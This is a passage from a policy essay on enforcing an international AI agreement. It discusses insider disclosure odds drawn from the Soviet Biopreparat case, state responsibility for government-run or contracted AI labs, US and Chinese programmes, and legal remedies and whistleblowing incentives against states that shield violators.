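If Biopreparat had 15,000 employees on average before Pasechnik left, and one in ten knew its purpose, then one disclosure in 15 years means that each person who knew had about a 0.004% chance of disclosing it in a given year. At that rate, a secret AI project of 200 people would have less than a 1% chance each year of being exposed by an insider. Both assumptions are rough, and some insiders may have informed foreign governments without the public learning of it.

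Britain and the United States responded mildly. In 1990 they protested privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, because they did not want to embarrass him or endanger other arms agreements. He denied that there was an offensive programme but let their experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts evaded questions, and the visitors left convinced that the work was offensive. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992 and banned further work. A plan for mutual visits broke down within a few years, and the defence ministry never opened its own laboratories to foreign inspectors.

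In the earlier formula for deterring a state, L was close to zero, because nobody imposed sanctions over Biopreparat and the United States later paid to dismantle the plant at Stepnogorsk. Biopreparat belonged to the state from the beginning, so attribution would have been easy, but other governments did not know what it was doing. Once they did, they had more urgent business with Moscow. A frontier developer could provide even better cover for a secret AI project than a vaccine plant did for germ weapons, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night.

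### Government-led AI projects

Some American advisers want the government to run frontier AI development itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists to consider how such a project could work. They argue that private laboratories are too easy for China to spy on. They also want the project to disrupt similar efforts by rivals, and discuss whether the government should nationalise the laboratories or hire them as contractors.

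A laboratory's legal form would affect how its conduct is attributed to the state. If it were nationalised as part of a government department, it would fall under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, and nobody would have to prove who ordered a particular training run. A contractor would fall under Article 8, and other states would need evidence that the government had instructed it. The Defense Production Act might let a US president compel companies to join a centralized project and give that project so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that lawyers dispute whether this would be possible without approval from Congress or the courts.

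Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make such a project safer, without saying whether it would be a good idea. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject new training runs, and staff could object anonymously through a representative. Another team would develop methods to verify compliance with an international agreement. These measures could slow a reckless project, but they would be less effective against a government that had decided to cheat, because staff objections would go to the project's leaders and executive branch officials, who might have ordered the cheating.

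The United States has not gone this far. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, directing the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data into an AI platform for science. In the mission's first month, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but its stated aim is faster scientific discovery, and it does not direct any company to build superintelligence.

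China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. Xi Jinping has headed the commission that oversees it since 2017. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret, so a Chinese developer would have weak legal grounds to refuse a secret request. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2025 that most of the main suppliers of AI to the Chinese military had no reported state ownership. Some specialists, including Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, have argued that the policy is less coherent in practice than American officials often claim, and that many private companies have struggled to work with the military.

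Neither programme is evidence that a state directed a firm to violate an agreement. Under the effective control test, public money, military customers and even a seat on the board are not enough to show direction. Investigators would have to look for an instruction about the forbidden run itself, in a contract's specifications, an allocation of government chips or an official's approval of the budget. An AI agreement could reverse the burden of proof, so that any run on government-owned chips counted as the state's unless the state showed otherwise. This rule would be simple to apply, but it would make governments answer for a dishonest university researcher who exceeded the limit on a public supercomputer.

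### Remedies for shielding

An AI agreement could treat the failure to prosecute as a breach in itself. The anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) forbids its members to let economic interests, relations with another state or the company's identity influence an investigation. Britain was a party to the convention when it dropped the BAE case, and the OECD's reviewers criticised Britain but had no power to punish it. Prosecutors also drop cases for good reasons, such as weak evidence, and outsiders would struggle to tell these from bad ones. The International Criminal Court can take over when a state's own proceedings are meant to protect the suspect or involve unjustified delay, but its judges can take months or years to decide this, and a forbidden run would be over by then. Fixed deadlines for opening an investigation and preserving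 records would be easier to check, although a government could meet them and still let the firm off.

Scher would involve foreign investigators earlier, through search warrants from an international judge, so that domestic officials couldn't ignore a violation or tip off the suspect. The host country would consent to the judge's appointment, which would make the warrants more acceptable. But a government that planned to cheat could withhold its consent or insist on a friendly judge.

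Other members could also prosecute the firm and its managers, as the United States did with BAE. The MIRI draft would need a clause that allowed this for violations committed entirely abroad. The main danger is retaliation. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at the request of American prosecutors, who accused her of misleading a bank about the company's business in Iran. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It held them until September 2021 and released them on the day Meng went home under a deal with the prosecutors. Governments could also misuse such powers to harm a rival's best developer, so many governments would hesitate to grant them.

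Scher proposes that world leaders declare secret frontier work an offence, even under orders. This is meant to address cases where a state directs a firm to break the agreement. An engineer who was secretly ordered to do such work could cite the public declaration. Rival governments would also see it, and a leader who later broke it would have to persuade many subordinates that it did not apply to them. But a leader could still secretly order what they had publicly renounced, as Soviet leaders did with biological weapons. The declaration would be more useful if national law protected staff who refused such orders from dismissal or imprisonment, though the government that gave the order would also have to enforce that law.

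Alibek's tour of American laboratories suggests that an agreement could encourage whistleblowing by letting scientists from each country regularly visit the other's data centres. Many people who work on a secret project may do so because they believe the other side has one. The visits might convince some of them otherwise, which would remove their main reason to stay silent. A government planning to cheat would probably send only scientists it trusted, but the Soviet government trusted Alibek when it sent him.
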